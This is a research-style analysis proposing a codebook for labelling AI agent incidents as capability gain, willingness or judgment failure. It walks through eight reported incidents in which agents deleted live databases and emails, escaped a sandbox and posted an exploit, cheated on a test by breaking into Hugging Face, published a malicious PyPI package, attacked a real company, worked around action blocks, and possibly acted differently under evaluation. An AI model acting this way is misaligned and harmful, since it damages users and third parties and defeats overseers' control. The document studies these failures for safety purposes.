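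High agreement between AI coders would not reveal a shared bias like this. Suppose 50 of 100 incidents are judgment failures and 50 are cases of willingness, and two AI coders both mislabel the same 25 cases of willingness as judgment failures. Their kappa with each other is 1, but against the correct labels it is only 0.5, and they attribute only 25 incidents to willingness instead of 50. Repeating the coding with the same model doesn't solve this either, because it only tests whether the model is consistent. In MIT's test, Opus 4.6 gave the same answer on repeated runs 94% of the time.

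A better check would include incidents whose causes researchers already know, such as transcripts from models they had deliberately misinformed or trained to break rules. It would also use AI coders from more than one developer. METR had Claude Opus 4.7 grade incidents from its own system card, so a bias towards its own behaviour could have affected the scores. *The Collaboration Tax* hid the model's name from its human annotators, but this may help less with an AI coder that can recognise a familiar style of reasoning.

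### Labels that depend on what an agent believed

None of these studies had coders choose between capability gain, willingness and judgment failure, so their figures are only indirect evidence of how well coders would agree on those labels. Capability gain should be the easiest of the three to agree on if coders can see how an earlier model did on the same task. The other two are harder because they depend on what the agent believed. Coders who have only a news report must guess what it believed, and the dispute over the malicious change to Hugging Face's repository shows that even a full transcript may not settle the question.

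Coders can also agree because they share a rule, not because the evidence supports their label. Shaffer Shane and colleagues told their AI model to treat doubtful cases as ordinary errors. Two coders who followed that rule might agree on nearly every thinly documented incident, even with no evidence of a mistake. Letting coders answer "cannot tell" would show where evidence is lacking. That would probably be the most common answer for incidents known only from the news.

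Coders could answer narrower questions instead and derive the label from the answers:

- Could an earlier model with the same access have done the same thing?
- Was the limit still in the agent's context when it acted?
- Did its reasoning mention the limit or the possible harm?
- Did it stop in reruns after someone corrected a fact without adding a prohibition?

Coders need experiments to answer the first and last questions, and can answer the other two from a log. Even if two coders agree on each question 90% of the time, they will give the same four answers for only about 66% of incidents, assuming their disagreements are independent across questions. But they will know which questions they disagree on, and can look for the missing evidence or improve the definition.

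A direct test would be to give coders the same incidents with increasing amounts of evidence, starting with the news report, then adding the log, and then the results of reruns. If agreement on willingness and judgment increased at each stage, the labels would be workable, but the public record would contain too little evidence to apply them reliably. If agreement stayed low even with all the evidence, the problem would be the definitions. Such a test needs more cases than anyone has assembled. With two equally common labels and 80% agreement, kappa is 0.6, and measuring it to within ±0.1 takes about 250 incidents. Kumar and colleagues' registry has 92 safety failures, and few if any of them come with logs and reruns.

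Coders may disagree even when they use reruns. Anthropic's reruns of Mythos 5 pointed to judgment failure, while those by Järviniemi and colleagues pointed to willingness, perhaps because the two groups inserted their corrections at different points. Before coding starts, someone has to decide where in the transcript to insert the correction and how many more turns to give the agent after it.

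## The labels applied to eight incidents

Coders need written rules for choices such as where to insert a correction, or each coder will settle them differently. The definitions of capability gain, willingness and judgment failure can be turned into a six-step procedure:

1. Name the action to be explained, such as "deleted the production database". If an incident contains several harmful actions, code each one separately.
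2. Ask whether an earlier model with the same access could have done it. If not, code a capability gain.
3. Ask whether the facts and the limit were plain to the agent when it acted. If they were, code willingness.
4. Ask whether the agent stops when someone corrects its reading with a fact and adds no prohibition. If it stops, code a judgment failure. If it goes on, code willingness.
5. List the deployment conditions that let the action take effect. Record these as contributing causes alongside the labels.
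6. Grade the evidence: A if researchers reran the model, B if investigators read the full transcript, C if there are only public reports.

An action can have several labels, and "undetermined" is a valid answer. A label that rests on grade C evidence or an imperfect test is only "probable".

### Rules for difficult cases

Only corrections about whether an action is harmful or allowed should count in step 4. The Hugging Face agents falsely believed that a scorer would read their transcripts. This belief made the attack look useful but gave them no reason to think it was permitted, so correcting the belief would not make the attack a judgment failure.

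An agent should also be coded as willing if it notes in its own reasoning a real chance of serious harm and goes ahead without checking. Claude Mythos 5 did this before it published its malicious package on PyPI. In the transcript that Anthropic analysed, the model wrote that the registration page's bot protection "smells like the REAL internet". One action later it reasoned that uploading to the real PyPI would be a supply-chain attack and not okay, then decided it was fairly confident that the internet was simulated. Answers to questions that researchers insert later should not count, because the question may have prompted the doubt.

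Coders also need a threshold for "stops". Suppose a correction has to reduce the rate of the action by at least four-fifths. Anthropic's banner denying access cut Claude Opus 4.7's use of the real company's site by only two-thirds, but attempts to write data, get around a login or scan the system fell from 21% of reruns to 2%, a drop of nine-tenths. The correction therefore passes only if the action is defined as tampering with the system rather than using it, so coders have to define the action before they see the results. Even the tampering category leaves out some of the harm, because downloading users' records counted as reading.

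Researchers should test each correction placed in the latest tool output and also placed several turns earlier, because a reminder's effect on Mythos 5 faded within three turns.

"Undetermined" should be the default when the evidence is thin. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* argues that a bad action alone does not establish misalignment, and that researchers who investigated worrying behaviour have mostly found benign explanations.

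Experiments receive higher grades than transcripts, although Anthropic says it trusts written reasoning and answers to follow-up questions most, because researchers have the most experience interpreting them. It is less certain about resampling, whose results depend on how researchers set it up. Experiments still deserve the top grade on questions of cause, since Anthropic relied on stated reasons for an explanation it later withdrew. Even grade A evidence does not settle every label, because Anthropic's own researchers sometimes disagreed about what the evidence meant.

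### The eight incidents

| Incident | Labels | Grade | Main deployment condition | Finding that would change the labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replit's agent deleted a live database during a code freeze | Undetermined | C | Live access without an approval step | Reasoning that mentions the freeze just before the deletion (willingness), or a log showing that the freeze had dropped out of context (judgment failure) |
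| OpenClaw deleted emails after apparently losing the order to wait | Judgment failure (probable) | C | Power to delete, and no way to stop it by phone | A log showing that it read the stop messages and carried on (willingness) |
| Kiro deleted a live AWS environment in order to rebuild it | Undetermined | C | Broad permissions and no second approval | Logs showing whether it knew that customers relied on the environment |
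| An early Claude Mythos Preview escaped a sandbox on request, then posted its exploit online unasked | Escape: capability gain (probable). Posting: undetermined | C | A test machine that could reach some internet services | Opus 4.6 managing the same escape (no capability gain), or the model's reasoning before it posted |
| OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face while trying to cheat on a test | Willingness | B | Most safeguards removed, and testing restarted after warnings | Reruns in which a fact about harm or permission stops the attack (judgment failure), or an older model failing at the same steps (adds capability gain) |
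| Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into an open-source project during a UK AISI test | Willingness | A | Open internet access and no live monitoring built for the test | The model stopping when the same facts appear in the latest tool output (adds judgment failure) |
| Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI | Willingness and judgment failure | A | Internet access left open by mistake | The upload going ahead although the model had received the decisive fact several turns earlier (weakens judgment failure) |
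| Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that it said it was authorised to access | Judgment failure (probable) | A | Internet access left open by mistake | The attack continuing after a bare fact about who owned the site (willingness) |

These labels are one reading of the evidence. No second coder has applied the procedure, so the table includes no measure of agreement between coders. The eight cases are unusually prominent, so they can't show how common each cause is.

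The Opus 4.7 label is only probable, despite the reruns, because the banner that deterred the model also served as an order to stay out. The procedure doesn't add willingness to the label because the model hardly ever questioned its permission unprompted. A coder who accepted the model's answers to inserted questions would add it, because in those answers the model conceded a real chance that the company was unrelated to the exercise.

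The predecessor question is hard to answer for the break-ins. According to BTW Media, Anthropic said that the attacks in its own tests used basic weaknesses and no zero-days, which suggests that older models had much of the necessary skill. Older models would sometimes have tried, too. Anthropic ran nine models from the point where Mythos 5 had committed to the PyPI plan. Mythos 5 held back in about 23% of reruns, the older Opus 4.8 in about 80%, and most of the rest in 53% to 67%. The difference suggests that Mythos 5 was more willing to take the next step. But each rerun lasted one turn, so the reruns don't show whether an older model would have continued for more than 1,300 further actions until it published the package.

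Ability may have mattered more in the UK AISI incident. Järviniemi and colleagues found that when Opus 5, Mythos 5.1 and GPT-5.6 Sol stopped short of an attack in the institute's 100 simulated scenarios, they mostly reasoned that it would be out of scope or harmful. Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 mostly cited practical barriers, such as not being able to get an email account.

If practical barriers kept Opus 4.8 from attacking more often, part of the large gap between its attack rate and Mythos 5's comes from a difference in ability. Opus 4.8 also often ran out of context, which may have lowered its rate. Researchers could rerun the scenarios with working email and GitHub accounts for both models. If Opus 4.8 then attacked about as often as Mythos 5, the incident would also need a capability gain label.

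Growing ability can also make an old deployment decision unsafe. AISI had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models, and admits that it was too slow to revisit this as models became more capable. It now treats secure test environments as essential whether or not a model behaves as expected, and it investigated alignment as an additional dimension of the incident (UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026)). Step 5 likewise records deployment conditions alongside the labels, not as alternatives to them. For the attack on Hugging Face, one of those conditions was the absence of OpenAI's production guardrails, which would have detected the incident as unsafe, according to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*.

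### Two changes of rule

Many people who run incident databases would want a single primary cause for each incident, because single causes are easier to count. One way to choose it is to ask which one change would have prevented the harm. Under that rule, deployment is the primary cause of all eight incidents, because an agent without the necessary access can't do the damage. The rule is defensible for deciding what to fix first, but it doesn't show how the agents differed.

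If coders can choose only among the three explanations that concern the agent, the PyPI case needs a tie-break. A coder who focuses on the reruns would choose judgment failure, because one unambiguous fact was enough to stop the upload. Focusing on the moment when the model chose its plan would instead favor willingness, because the model usually conceded, when asked shortly afterwards, that there might be real-world effects. The Mythos Preview case would probably count as a capability gain, since the model could not have posted the exploit without first escaping.

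The other change is to accept what agents say they believed. Mythos 5's attack in the UK AISI incident would become a judgment failure, because the agent called the people it was targeting "personas". The PyPI case would lose its willingness label, roughly matching Anthropic's view in July. If coders also accepted confessions made afterwards, the Replit and OpenClaw deletions would become cases of willingness, because both agents admitted violating an instruction.

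| Coding rule | Capability gain | Willingness | Judgment failure | Undetermined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Several labels allowed | 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| One primary cause, deployment not eligible | 1 | 2 or 3 | 3 or 2 | 2 |
| Beliefs stated during the incident accepted | 1 | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| Later confessions accepted as well | 1 | 3 | 3 | 2 |

Each figure is a number of incidents, with Mythos Preview counted twice where the rule allows several labels. The first and last rows each have three cases of willingness but share only the attack on Hugging Face. Two databases could therefore have nearly identical totals but different labels for half of the incidents.

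Accepting stated beliefs is a defensible rule. The Hugging Face label depends on agents having written that the attack was out of scope. A coder can believe those agents and still doubt Mythos 5, because their statements counted against continuing, while Mythos 5's statements excused it. Reruns also gave researchers a reason to doubt Mythos 5. Still, a coder who believes admissions more readily than excuses will find more willingness, and the codebook should acknowledge this bias. Järviniemi and colleagues take a somewhat similar position, recommending that bad behaviour be treated as important evidence of an alignment failure even when the model writes in its reasoning that it is in a simulation.

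### A trial of agreement

Researchers could test whether other people would apply these labels the same way at each level of evidence: a news-style report, the full log, and the log with rerun results. Two coders would work independently at each level. No coder would see the same incident at two levels, because a guess based on the news-style report could influence how they read the log.

About 250 incidents would probably be enough for two equally common labels. Rare labels need a larger sample, or one that deliberately includes more incidents with those labels. Searches of old transcripts could supply some real cases. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that AISI has scanned about 40,000 of its own transcripts for similar behaviour. METR's catalogue of 44 incidents would be a poor sample by itself because it includes only deliberate incidents.

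Researchers could stage the rest in sealed environments and keep everything needed for reruns. In some incidents they would remove a limit from the agent's context, as Ying and colleagues did, and in others use a model they had trained to break rules. They could then check whether the coders' labels were correct, as well as whether the coders agreed.

The coders would not know which company or model was involved, what the company had called the incident or how much damage followed. Anthropic's label should be hidden because the company changed its explanation, and coders might follow whichever version they had read. Famous incidents are too easy to recognise, so they belong in the training examples. The codebook would fix the four-fifths threshold, the positions of each correction and the number of turns after it. If practice revealed an ambiguous rule, the researchers would change it before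 the main coding began.

Six coders would need 1,375 hours in total to code 250 incidents, if coding an incident took 15 minutes from a news report, an hour from a log and 90 minutes with rerun results. An hour is optimistic for a log of several million tokens, so coders would probably have to work from extracts, and whoever chose the extracts could influence the labels.

The researchers would calculate kappa separately for each label and report how often coders answered "undetermined". Otherwise, overall kappa could be high even if coders agreed poorly on causes. Suppose both coders mark the same 90 of 100 incidents undetermined. Each coder labels five of the other ten willingness and five judgment failure, and the two agree on six of them. Kappa is about 0.78 for all 100 incidents but only 0.20 for those ten.

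### Whether the labels predict the remedy

The trial should also check whether the labels predict which remedy works, because even perfect agreement would not make them useful. For each staged incident, researchers would try supplying the missing fact, repeating the limit, blocking the action, and switching to a differently trained version of the model. If the labels are useful, supplying the missing fact should help most with judgment failures, and different training should help most with willingness.

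This check can easily become circular, because step 4 uses the effect of a factual correction to assign the label, so the label would predict that effect. Coders who make predictions should work only from the news report or the log. Coders who see rerun results could instead predict the effects of remedies that the reruns did not include.

Anthropic tested one remedy, an auto mode in its coding product Claude Code that checks each proposed action and blocks dangerous ones. It estimates that auto mode would have blocked 66% of Mythos 5's actions in the PyPI incident and 55% of Opus 4.7's. In a limited number of reruns, Opus 4.7 generally stopped attacking the real company after a block, while Mythos 5 often tried to get around the block with similar actions. That fits a judgment failure in Opus 4.7 and some willingness in Mythos 5, but a block also prohibits the action, and two incidents are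 far too few to test a prediction.

To be worth using, the labels must also lead to the right remedy more often than always choosing the most common one would. If supplying a missing fact is the only fix for 60 of 100 incidents and different training is the only fix for the other 40, always supplying the fact works 60% of the time.

A remedy can also appear to work because the agent has recognised a test. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the UK institute disagree on whether newer models behaved better because of better training or because they were aware of being evaluated. Researchers would have to look for this awareness in more than one way, because Mythos 5 rarely mentioned that it might be in an alignment test during the institute's runs, but identified such a test in 45% of its answers when asked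 what the exercise was for.
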